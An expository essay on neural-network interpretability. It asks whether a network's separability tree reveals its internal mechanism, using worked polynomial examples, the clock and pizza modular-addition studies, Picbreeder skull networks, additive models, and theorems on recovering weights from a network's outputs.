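A node's quantity can be expressed on different scales if the rest of the formula changes to compensate. The running example is u² + v² when the node quantities are u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₃² + x₄², and p + q when they are p = u² and q = v². Both formulas have the same tree, so the tree doesn't determine whether u and v are squared at the lower nodes or at the root. Anyone searching a network for one of these quantities has to allow for every such scale.

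We can remove most of this freedom by deciding how the parent node combines its branches. Bergstrom shows that if two sums of this kind represent the same preferences, their parts differ only by a common multiplier and added constants. In the running example, requiring the root to add its branches rules out u and v as the node quantities and leaves only p + c and q − c, for any constant c. However, adding the branches is a convention for writing the function, since multiplying exp(p) by exp(q) and taking the logarithm gives the same output.

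### The choice of inputs

The function xy becomes a sum if we change its inputs to u = x + y and v = x − y. It then equals u²/4 − v²/4, which is a function of u plus a function of v. The cross-derivative is 1 with respect to x and y, but 0 with respect to u and v. Each pair of inputs determines the other, so both contain the same information. One of the trained KANs described earlier multiplies this way, although its inputs are x and y.

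In this example only the label at the root changes, but a change of inputs can also remove a branch. The function x₁x₂ + x₃² has a node for x₁ and x₂. If the dataset contains w = x₁ + x₃ instead of x₃, the function becomes x₁x₂ + (w − x₁)², and no pair of inputs passes the symmetry test. For instance, the slope along x₁ divided by the slope along x₂ is now (x₂ − 2(w − x₁))/x₁, which depends on w. A tree therefore describes how a function is organised relative to a particular list of inputs. The natural list for a network is the one it receives, but whoever prepared the data chose that list.

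The inputs on the list must also be able to vary independently. Bergstrom's definition assumes that the possible values of one group never depend on the values of the others, and *Decomposition of Utility Functions on Subsets of Product Sets* (1996) notes that the standard theorem for additive and multiplicative forms makes the same assumption. The assumption fails if one input can be calculated from another.

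*KAN 2.0* contains an example, though the paper uses it for a different purpose. An object's relativistic mass is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is its mass at rest, v its speed and c the speed of light. The networks received these three inputs plus β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). The formulas m₀γ and m₀/√(1 − β²) agree on every possible data point, but one has γ as a leaf and the other has β. Two KANs that differed only in random seed found different solutions, one using β and the other not. The paper recommends choosing between such solutions by their error. After further training, a network without β had a test error of 0.000002, compared with 0.00065 for one without γ. Since both formulas are exact, this difference shows which input suits that small network better.

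### The range of the inputs and the accuracy of the fit

A function can have one tree over part of its range and another over the whole. Consider

f = x₁x₂ + x₃ × max(0, x₁ − 1)

As long as x₁ stays below 1, f equals x₁x₂ and x₃ has no effect. If x₁ ranges only from 1 to 2, all three inputs interact and no pair forms a group. A tree inferred from data with x₁ below 1 would be correct for those data but wrong when x₁ is above 1.

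A narrow input range can also make a group of variables appear to pass the test when it does not. In x₁x₃ + x₂, the slope along x₁ divided by the slope along x₂ is x₃. If x₃ varies only between 0.99 and 1.01, this ratio is almost constant, so a test with a modest tolerance will report a node for x₁ and x₂. The node disappears when x₃ varies over a wider range.

The converter's test for sums also depends on the sampled range, because the code multiplies each cross-derivative by the spread of both inputs and compares the resulting score with a threshold, 0.1 by default. If the pykan tutorial's function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ were sampled over a tenth of the range, the scores for its interacting pairs would fall by a factor of 100, from above 0.3 to below 0.004. The test would then treat all six inputs as separate terms of a sum.

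Errors in the fitted network have similar effects. Udrescu and colleagues warn that the network's accuracy can vary strongly across the input space and become quite poor where training data are sparse or the network has to extrapolate. Errors in one sparsely sampled region can remove a branch from the tree, and errors can also add branches, as in the early trees for sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²).

Sometimes two trees are both reasonable, and the choice depends on how much accuracy we want. Udrescu and colleagues ran their program on data about kinetic energy, with mass, speed and the speed of light as inputs. It returned four formulas, each the most accurate for its complexity. One was Einstein's formula, mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), whose tree has a leaf for m and a node that joins v and c. Another was the classical approximation mv²/2, whose tree has no leaf for c. At one hundredth of the speed of light,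 the two formulas differ by less than one part in ten thousand. A network trained only on slower objects could fit its data almost perfectly with either tree.

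## Can networks with the same tree compute in different ways?

They can, because networks that compute the same function get the same tree however they work inside. We can build networks by hand that share a tree but work differently, and training also produces them. It is harder to say how different two such networks are, because they can follow the same procedure in outline and differ in the details.

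### Three networks for the running example

Suppose we build networks for f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)² from units that can add, square and multiply.

A nested network follows the tree. It computes u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₃² + x₄², squares both and adds the results.

An expanded network multiplies out the brackets, computing x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴ and the matching terms for x₃ and x₄. It then adds all six terms in one step, with weights 1, 2 and 1 for each group.

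A mixed network combines the two groups at the start. It computes s = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² and d = x₁² + x₂² − x₃² − x₄², and returns (s² + d²)/2. If u = x₁² + x₂² and v = x₃² + x₄², then s = u + v and d = u − v, so the terms containing uv cancel and the network returns the right answer, u² + v².

For the input (1, 2, 0, 3), the networks work as follows.

| Network | Intermediate quantities | Last step | Output |
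|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | u = 5, v = 9 | 5² + 9² | 106 |
| Expanded | 1, 4, 16 and 0, 0, 81 | 1 + 2×4 + 16 + 0 + 2×0 + 81 | 106 |
| Mixed | s = 14, d = −4 | (14² + (−4)²)/2 | 106 |

The gradients also match. The slope along x₁ is 4x₁u in the nested network, 4x₁³ + 4x₁x₂² in the expanded one and 2x₁(s + d) in the mixed one, and all three equal 20 here. The three networks' slopes also match for every other input, so the converter must return the same tree for all three.

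The software behind *KAN 2.0* includes a compiler that turns a formula into a KAN. It parses the formula into expressions and operations, moves the inputs to the first layer, and, where the layers need them, adds steps that only copy numbers. Since the compiler starts from the formula as written, the nested and expanded formulas should give KANs with different internal steps, but the converter would draw the same tree for both.

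No single unit in the expanded or mixed network holds u, but a weighted sum of units recovers it. In the mixed network, (s + d)/2 is u. In the expanded network, adding the three terms for x₁ and x₂ with weights 1, 2, 1 gives u², which works equally well as the node quantity because u is never negative. Whether these networks represent u therefore depends on whether a weighted sum of units counts as a quantity in the network.

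### Multiplying without multiplication nodes

Training produced a similar mixture of inputs in the KAN described earlier that multiplies x and y by way of their sum and difference. It had no multiplication nodes, so it could only add numbers and apply learned curves to them. By the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, which gives these networks their name, that is enough to express any continuous function of several inputs. The network could also have used other formulas for the product:

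- xy = exp(log x + log y), if both inputs are positive
- xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2

The sum-and-difference method, known as quarter squares, took two addition nodes. The KAN with multiplication nodes used just one multiplication node, and all its learned curves were straight lines.

Both networks have the same tree, with x and y as leaves and a product at the root. The label "product" is correct for both functions, but only one network has a node that multiplies. An operation written on a tree is therefore not evidence that the network performs it.

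### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with more similar building blocks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 59. The numbers wrap around as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The task has two inputs, so any tree for it has a single branch point, whichever algorithm the network uses.

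Each network represents the numbers from 0 to 58 as vectors learned during training. It scores each of the 59 possible answers and chooses the one with the highest score. Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how information moves between positions. It could vary with the input in one network, but the researchers kept it constant in the other.

After training, the vectors in both networks usually formed circles. On a given circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. An earlier study had found an algorithm that adds these angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock:

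1. Place a and b on the circle at (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the combined angle, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

They found that the network with constant attention used another algorithm, the pizza, which works inside the circle:

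1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2.
3. Double that angle, using absolute values instead of products. The result points in the direction w(a + b), and its length is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.
4. Give each candidate c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

A clock face shows why the averaging works. On a clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1. They sit at 300° and 90°, measured clockwise from 12, and their midpoint lies at 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. The numbers 7 and 6 also add up to 1. Their midpoint lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side, and doubling gives 390°, which is also 30°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line, and the regions around these lines are the pizza slices.

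The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 (the centre), although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the clock network.

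The two algorithms can be told apart because the score of the correct answer depends on a − b in the pizza but not in the clock. Distance irrelevance measures this on a scale from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for none. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The gradients of the scores with respect to the two input vectors also differ between the algorithms. The pizza adds these vectors together, so a small change to either has the same effect. The similarity of the gradients was 99 per cent in the pizza network and 33 per cent in the clock network.

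However, all 59 scores are part of each network's output, so the two networks compute the same function only if we look just at the answer they choose. This makes them a less clean example than the nested and expanded networks, whose outputs agree exactly. Using artificial data, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also found that the set of waves used to describe the clock explained 81 per cent of the variation in pizza scores, and vice versa, so a fairly good fit to the scores does not identify the algorithm.

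### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. We could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 and combining the two results.

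This cannot work exactly for 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A neuron's input rises and falls in a wave as a or b goes round the circle, and the neuron is active near the crests. It therefore raises the scores of a set of possible answers instead of identifying an exact remainder. Neurons with other frequencies raise the scores of other sets, and only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency.

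They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer ahead of all others by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough.

To test the account, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons' activity with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed an additional kind of wave. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. These results are good evidence that the wave description captures what the networks need to solve the task, but the networks could still differ in how they produce and combine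 the waves. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with a linked list or a queue, producing different compiled code for the same abstract algorithm.

In a follow-up study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction at a lower level too. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons just after attention by frequency, and examined the inputs to those neurons. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within a group, and the inputs formed the disc characteristic of a pizza network. They conclude that the ideal clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

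They found another arrangement in a network without attention that receives the vectors for a and b side by side. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc, so the authors treat both as members of one family. But the flattening loses information, since (3, 10) and (10, 3) are separate points on the torus but the same point on the disc.

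The two transformers are also not quite the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and found that, on average, the earlier gradient measure still differed clearly between the types, though it could not classify every network. Some neurons in the transformers with variable attention also had a term for the combined angle, which the clock requires.

Whether two of these networks have different mechanisms therefore depends on the level of description. Their weights differ between training runs, and their frequencies can too. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. Many of these differences disappear if we compare only how the networks combine waves, whatever their frequencies.

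The same applies to the running example. Suppose we change the expanded network so that it first adds the three terms for x₁ and x₂, then the three for x₃ and x₄, and then the two totals. It now has a unit that holds u², but it still never squares a sum, so its individual operations differ from those of the nested network. Both networks, however, reduce x₁ and x₂ to one number before combining them with the other inputs. If we read the tree as a mechanistic claim, we are claiming only that a network does this. That is true of both networks, but it is false of the mixed network if we require a single unit to hold each node quantity.

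### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have nearly the same outputs but very different internal organisation. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's whole input-output function. A hidden unit also has one activation for each pixel, so we can view its activations as a picture too.

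The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. Users had no fixed target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a conventional layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a network with the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's picture looked identical to the original. The match was very close but not exact, so tests on second derivatives might still distinguish the two functions.

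The skull is almost symmetric about its vertical axis. A separability tree would not show this, because mirror symmetry involves only the input x, but it raises the same question. The symmetry is a property of the function, and a network could produce it by using one computation for both sides or by computing each side separately.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted to the output. Its hidden units produced only 24 distinct patterns, some of which corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the patterns were irregular for 12 layers, and the two sides became symmetric only at the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means features that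 should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, the changes distorted the skull and almost always broke the symmetry. They found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without altering the rest, whereas weights that changed the apple's size in the trained network also changed its stem. The researchers printed examples chosen to show both methods at their best, but published the full set.

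In the running example, such a test can separate networks that give the same output for every input. Suppose we raise the weight on x₁² from 1 to 1.1. In the nested network, u becomes 1.1x₁² + x₂². The output changes, but x₁ and x₂ still affect it through one quantity, so the tree keeps its branches. In the mixed network, we make the same change only where x₁² enters s. The output gains terms such as 0.1x₁²v, which links x₁ to x₃ and x₄ without involving x₂. The pair x₁ and x₂ now fails the symmetry test, and their node disappears from the tree.

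The test therefore shows which other functions lie close to the original in the space of weights, which we cannot learn from the original function alone. This matters for further training, which moves the network to nearby weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) connects the distinction to the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. Thomas (2025) makes a related theoretical point about causal models in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*. If we can intervene only on observable variables, different internal mechanisms can produce the same result for every such intervention.

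### How far the skull result generalises

The trained network might be organised in an orderly way that individual units do not show, just as no unit of the mixed network shows u. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by redrawing each layer in terms of its principal components, the combinations of units that vary most. The patterns became slightly more orderly but remained far from those of the evolved network. Changing weights along random directions, which does not favour individual units, also gave meaningless distortions. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the irregular patterns, though the network could still encode the features in a more complicated way. Networks with only ReLUs had similarly irregular patterns, so the result does not depend on the unusual activation functions in Picbreeder networks.

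A more serious limitation is that the study covers three pictures and trains each network on just one. A network that had to draw many different skulls might benefit from learning the symmetry they share. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that every network trained by gradient descent must be fractured. They also suspect that the fixed target matters more than the training algorithm. In earlier work, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder produced larger, less economical networks when it had to reproduce a given picture.

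Later work found that the outcome depends on the architecture and the training objective. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a second network that compresses each hidden unit's pattern into a few numbers and reconstructs the pattern from them. Training penalised the main network for patterns that the second network could not reconstruct. The main network then produced a nearly identical butterfly with much more regular hidden patterns.

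So fractured organisation is not inevitable. But this experiment strengthens the case against inferring mechanism from outputs, because three networks with the same architecture now produce almost the same butterfly while being organised differently.

It is less clear what the pictures imply about large models. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how a transformer can represent independent parts of a process in perpendicular sets of directions, which is closer to the unified ideal. Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence of fracture in language models, but much of it comes from behaviour. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different algorithms for the two sums. The errors show that its output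 depended on the kind of object, but a single adding procedure could also have produced them if the model sometimes passed it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but as Kumar and colleagues point out, its correct answers do not show whether it had learned one general procedure or covered more cases.

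## Can anything short of looking inside show that a network follows its tree?

Outputs alone cannot distinguish networks that compute the same function, but we often know more about a network than a sample of its outputs. We may know its architecture, and in principle we could know its function exactly. We may also have reason to think that training favours computations that use few resources, as following the tree often does.

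Only the architecture can guarantee that a network follows a branch of its tree, and only where the builders restricted the connections. For some networks, knowing the input-output function exactly is enough to determine every weight, but a tree keeps too little information about the function for this to help. Arguments from efficiency depend on how we measure efficiency, and for some functions the most efficient computation does not follow the tree.

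### Networks built in separate parts

An additive model passes each input through its own function and adds the results, as in f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃). In the neural additive model, one of several versions reviewed in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026), each function is a small neural network. No unit in the network for x₁ receives x₂ or x₃, so we know from the design that the model computes something from x₁ alone and then adds it to the rest.

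Some additive models also have a function for each pair of inputs. If its functions are flexible enough, such a model can compute the running example, f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², in more than one way. The function for x₁ and x₂ could return (x₁² + x₂²)², which is u², a rescaled version of the node quantity u = x₁² + x₂². It could also return only 2x₁²x₂² and leave x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ to the single-input functions. Then x₁ and x₂ reach the output by three separate routes, none of which carries u. The design keeps x₁ and x₂ apart from x₃ and x₄ until the final addition, but it does not guarantee the node that joins x₁ and x₂.

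A bottleneck gives a stronger guarantee. Users can build one into a KAN with the kind of modules that *KAN 2.0* used to find the formula qvB/m. For a function with the running example's tree, a user can place x₁ and x₂ in a module that spans two layers and ends in a single node, whose value we call *a*. The later layers receive no other information about x₁ and x₂, so if the network computes *f* exactly, *a* must be a rescaled version of *u*.

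Two settings of x₁ and x₂ with different values of u must give different values of a, or the output would wrongly be the same for both. The settings that share a value of u form a circle. If a varied around one circle, it would also vary around every nearby circle, because a is continuous, and it would cover an interval of values on each. These intervals could not overlap, since different circles need different values of a. But a line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals, and there are uncountably many nearby circles. So a is constant on each circle and differs between circles.

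In this case, the design and the function together show that the network represents u and uses it, without anyone looking at its activations. A trained network fits f only approximately, so this conclusion is also approximate.

The guarantee no longer holds if the module ends in two nodes instead of one. They could pass on x₁² and x₂² separately, and the later layers could expand the polynomial. Even with a single node, we do not know how the module computes u. It could square x₁ and x₂ and add the results, or it could compute ((x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)²)/2, which gives the same result.

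### Models made of products

Liu and Hiabu's own method, Tensor Separation Learning, multiplies curves where an additive model adds them. Each stage of the model has one positive curve per input and multiplies them together, then subtracts a second product of the same kind. The prediction is the sum of the stages:

prediction = Σ [λ₊ m₊₁(x₁) m₊₂(x₂) … − λ₋ m₋₁(x₁) m₋₂(x₂) …]

Every stage has its own m and λ, where m is a curve and λ is a constant. A user can plot all the curves and so inspect the model's parts.

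A model's parts can reveal effects that summaries of its output hide. One common summary, partial dependence, is the average prediction as one input changes. Liu and Hiabu tested it on y = x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) plus noise, with independent inputs and an average x₃ of −1. Since 1 + x₃ averages zero, the partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, although x₁ strongly affects y. Partial dependence works when applied separately to each product in the model, because averaging over the other inputs only multiplies a curve by a constant. These separate curves showed the effect of x₁, but obtaining them requires splitting the model into its parts.

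The design guarantees the products, but it does not guarantee that they follow the tree. To approximate the part of f that depends on x₁ and x₂, the model could add x₁⁴, 2x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴, none of which is a rescaled version of u. It could also use

(e^(hu) + e^(−hu) − 2)/h²

which is close to u² when h is small. Each exponential here is a curve in x₁ times a curve in x₂, since e^(hu) = e^(hx₁²) × e^(hx₂²), and each is a rescaled version of u. Both versions fit the design, and only the second has parts that correspond to the node.

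The data also don't determine the curves. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data, we can halve the curve for negative x₁ and double the curve for negative x₂ without changing any prediction on such data. When the data are noisy, different sets of curves can also fit equally well. When Liu and Hiabu fitted one stage repeatedly to resampled data, the fits converged on two different sets of curves. We can be sure which curves a particular model uses, but another training run might have produced different ones.

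Some parts of a model exist only because of its design. In a model of Californian house prices, the first stage learned a longitude curve that is high at Los Angeles and San Francisco, and a latitude curve that is high at the Bay Area. Multiplying these curves also predicts high prices where the longitude of Los Angeles crosses the latitude of the Bay Area, which is inland desert. The second stage subtracts the excess. This correction is a real step in the model's computation, but it repairs an error that the multiplication introduced.

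Most networks have no such restrictions. In an ordinary perceptron, every unit in the first hidden layer receives every input, so the design guarantees no branch. Training may shrink some of the connections almost to zero, but we would need the weights to know. We can sometimes work out the weights from the outputs.

### Recovering the weights from the outputs

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, studied networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. He proved that, under certain conditions, the exact output for every possible input determines the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, except for two changes that don't affect how the network computes. We can reorder the units in a hidden layer, and we can reverse the sign of everything that enters and leaves a unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

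Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, outline the proof. It extends the network's function from real to complex inputs. On real inputs a tanh unit always stays between −1 and 1, but on complex inputs it becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, called poles. For a first-layer unit that computes tanh((wt + θ)/2) from a single input t, the poles are at

t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w for every whole number m.

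Their spacing gives the size of w. A weight of 2 puts them π apart, and 4 puts them π/2 apart. Their position then gives θ.

A second-layer unit takes the first layer's outputs as its input. Near a first-layer pole, this input grows without limit and passes through infinitely many of the values at which tanh becomes infinite, so the second-layer unit's poles cluster around each first-layer pole. Third-layer poles cluster around second-layer poles, and so on. The levels of clustering give the number of layers, and the pattern within each cluster gives the weights.

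One of Fefferman's conditions is that every weight is non-zero. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), the conditions exclude only a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy them with probability 1. But a network built in modules has many weights of exactly zero, so the original theorem does not cover networks that follow a tree by design.

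Later work closed this gap. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) resolved the question for tanh networks with general patterns of connections. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, use conditions that allow individual weights to be zero:

- each hidden unit has at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight
- no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a change of sign.

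They also show that a finite number of outputs is enough. If we know the architecture and it has P weights and biases, the exact outputs at almost any 2P + 1 inputs determine them all, up to reordering and sign changes. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output has 50 + 110 + 11 = 171 weights and biases, so its exact outputs at almost any 343 inputs would determine them.

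*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) obtained a similar result. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. For example, a first-layer unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3) produces a crease along the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 3. The equation of the line gives the unit's weights, except for their scale, since doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving those out of it doesn't change the function. Creases from later layers bend where they cross creases from earlier ones, and the angle of the bend gives the weight between the two units.

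Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm that searches for creases by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. They tested it on untrained networks and on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. The algorithm recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with up to four layers, and it recovered most of the second layer in two-layer networks.

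The missing weights reflect a limit of the theorem. If one unit is always off when the unit feeding it is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect any output, so no method could recover that weight from the function. Networks with ambiguities beyond reordering and rescaling have positive measure, so random weights can produce them. The theorem also assumes that adjacent flat pieces never lie in the same plane. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) stated that there was no simple way to check this assumption, even when the weights are known.

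### What the tree leaves out

The nested, expanded and mixed networks for the running example compute the same function in different ways. This does not contradict these theorems, because the networks consist of units that square or multiply, which the theorems do not cover.

No tanh network can compute the running example f exactly. The network's output is a weighted sum of numbers between −1 and 1, so it is bounded, whereas f grows without limit. An exact match is impossible even on a small box of inputs, because both functions are analytic and would agree everywhere if they agreed throughout the box. Every tanh network trained on f therefore computes f plus some error. If two of these networks have the same architecture, satisfy Grohs and Trödler's conditions and have genuinely different weights, their errors must differ. When networks fit f well, the evidence about how each one works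 is in these small errors, which the converter's thresholds are meant to filter out.

Suppose a tanh network with one hidden layer computed an exactly additive function, with x₁ in one part and x₃ in the other. The slope along x₁ would then not change with x₃. This slope is a sum of bumps, one for each unit that receives x₁. A result of Grohs and Trödler implies that bumps from units with different weights or biases cannot cancel exactly, as long as the network meets their conditions. So no unit that receives x₁ could also receive x₃. For such a network, an exact zero in the cross-derivative would show that the wiring follows the split.

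An approximate zero does not show this. Over a limited range, two tanh units can approximate a square, since

tanh(1 + hz) + tanh(1 − hz) − 2 tanh(1)

is nearly proportional to z² when h is small. Using two such pairs of units, we can build a network for x₁² + x₃² that computes ((x₁ + x₃)² + (x₁ − x₃)²)/2. All four units receive both inputs. With h = 0.1 and inputs between −1 and 1, the cross-derivative is never larger than about 0.02, while the second derivative along x₁ is about 2. The converter's default threshold for separability is 0.1, so it would report that the network adds a function of x₁ to a function of x₃. This is nearly true of the function, but not of any unit.

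There are also far too few possible trees to identify a network. Four inputs allow only 26 branching patterns, whereas the network in the earlier example has 171 parameters. If the tests pass or fail with some margin, we can change all 171 parameters slightly and still get the same tree.

For ReLU networks, the tree and the recovery method use different information. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm recovers the weights from creases in the network's function, while the converter relies on second derivatives, which are useless here because they are zero everywhere away from the creases. Fitting a smooth function to the outputs before drawing a tree avoids this problem, but it removes the creases needed to recover the weights.

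Real outputs also have limited precision. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method. For tanh networks, Grohs and Trödler prove that small errors in the measured outputs lead to bounded errors in the reconstructed function, though these can be many times larger. Their proof that standard algorithms find the right weights assumes exact outputs and a starting guess close to those weights. In earlier work on rounded outputs, they found that the error can fall slowly with more samples until the number of samples reaches a threshold, which may grow exponentially with the network's depth.

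When recovery succeeds, it gives us the weights, so we would be examining the network's internals after all. We would still have to work out whether those weights compute the quantities in the tree.

### Does efficiency favour the tree?

Another argument is based on how much computation the function requires. If the tree gives a method that needs much less computation than the alternatives, a network of modest size that fits the function well might be too small to have used most other methods.

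Approximation theory gives this argument its best support. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, compare how many units different networks need to approximate a function of n inputs to within an error ε. A shallow network has one hidden layer. If all we know about the function is that it has m continuous derivatives, the number of units a shallow network needs grows as

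ε^(−n/m)

Now suppose the function has a tree with two branches at every node, and the function at each node has m derivatives. A deep network with the same tree needs a number of units that grows only as

(n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

The deep network needs fewer units because it approximates n − 1 functions of two inputs, one per node, rather than a single function of n inputs. With eight inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.01, the formulas give 100,000,000 units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors.

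So if a network of a few hundred units fits such a function well, that may be strong evidence that it doesn't use a generic shallow method, but it is much weaker evidence that it follows the tree. The theorem shows that deep networks with the tree built into their connections are sufficient, but it doesn't show that every other deep network needs more units. The figure for shallow networks also describes the hardest functions with m derivatives, and a particular function can be far easier to fit. The running example, for instance, is a polynomial with only six terms.

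We can compare its three networks by counting the squarings and multiplications each one needs, ignoring weighted sums. The expanded network needs ten: four squares, four fourth powers and two products. The nested network needs six, four to square the inputs and two to square u and v. The mixed network also needs six, because it squares the inputs and then squares s = u + v and d = u − v. Economy therefore counts against the expanded network but can't distinguish the nested network from the mixed one.

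In fact, infinitely many networks tie with the nested one. For any angle α, let

p = u cos α + v sin α
q = v cos α − u sin α

Then p² + q² = u² + v², so a network can square p and q instead of u and v without extra computation. The mixed network is the case α = 45°, apart from scale and sign. A network keeps the two groups separate until the final addition only when α is a multiple of 90°.

### When sharing is cheaper

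For some functions, keeping the groups apart takes strictly more computation. This is surprising, since computing two unrelated things together would seem to take as much computation as computing them separately. *Quantum Mass Production Theorems* (Kretschmer, 2022) notes that direct-sum theorems, which confirm this expectation, hold in several settings, including communication complexity, which counts the bits that two parties must exchange. They fail for Boolean circuits, where the measure is the number of gates.

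Paul (1976), in *Realizing Boolean functions on disjoint sets of variables*, gives a simple example. Let f be a function of n bits, and let x and y be two separate lists of n bits. A further bit z chooses between them:

F(x, y, z) = f(x) if z is 1, and f(y) if z is 0

The bits in x affect F only through f(x), and those in y only through f(y). A circuit that follows this structure computes f twice, once on x and once on y, and then selects one of the results. A smaller circuit first selects x or y, using three gates per bit, and then computes f once. If f needs a million gates and x and y have 100 bits each, the first circuit needs at least 2,000,000 gates and the second at most 1,000,300.

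The smaller circuit shares some gates between the groups, and when z is 0, it never computes f(x). An experimenter would therefore not find both node quantities on every input, even though the tree describes F correctly.

Paul also proved that this does not depend on having a selector. For any small ε, there are arbitrarily complex functions f for which a circuit can compute "f(x) or f(y)" with at most 1 + ε times the gates needed for f alone. But he found that following the tree is always optimal when the function depends on all its inputs and a group of s inputs combines through only s − 1 gates, the fewest that could join them. For example, a group that enters a function only through "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" needs two gates. Sharing can therefore save gates only when the part under the node takes more than s − 1 gates to compute.

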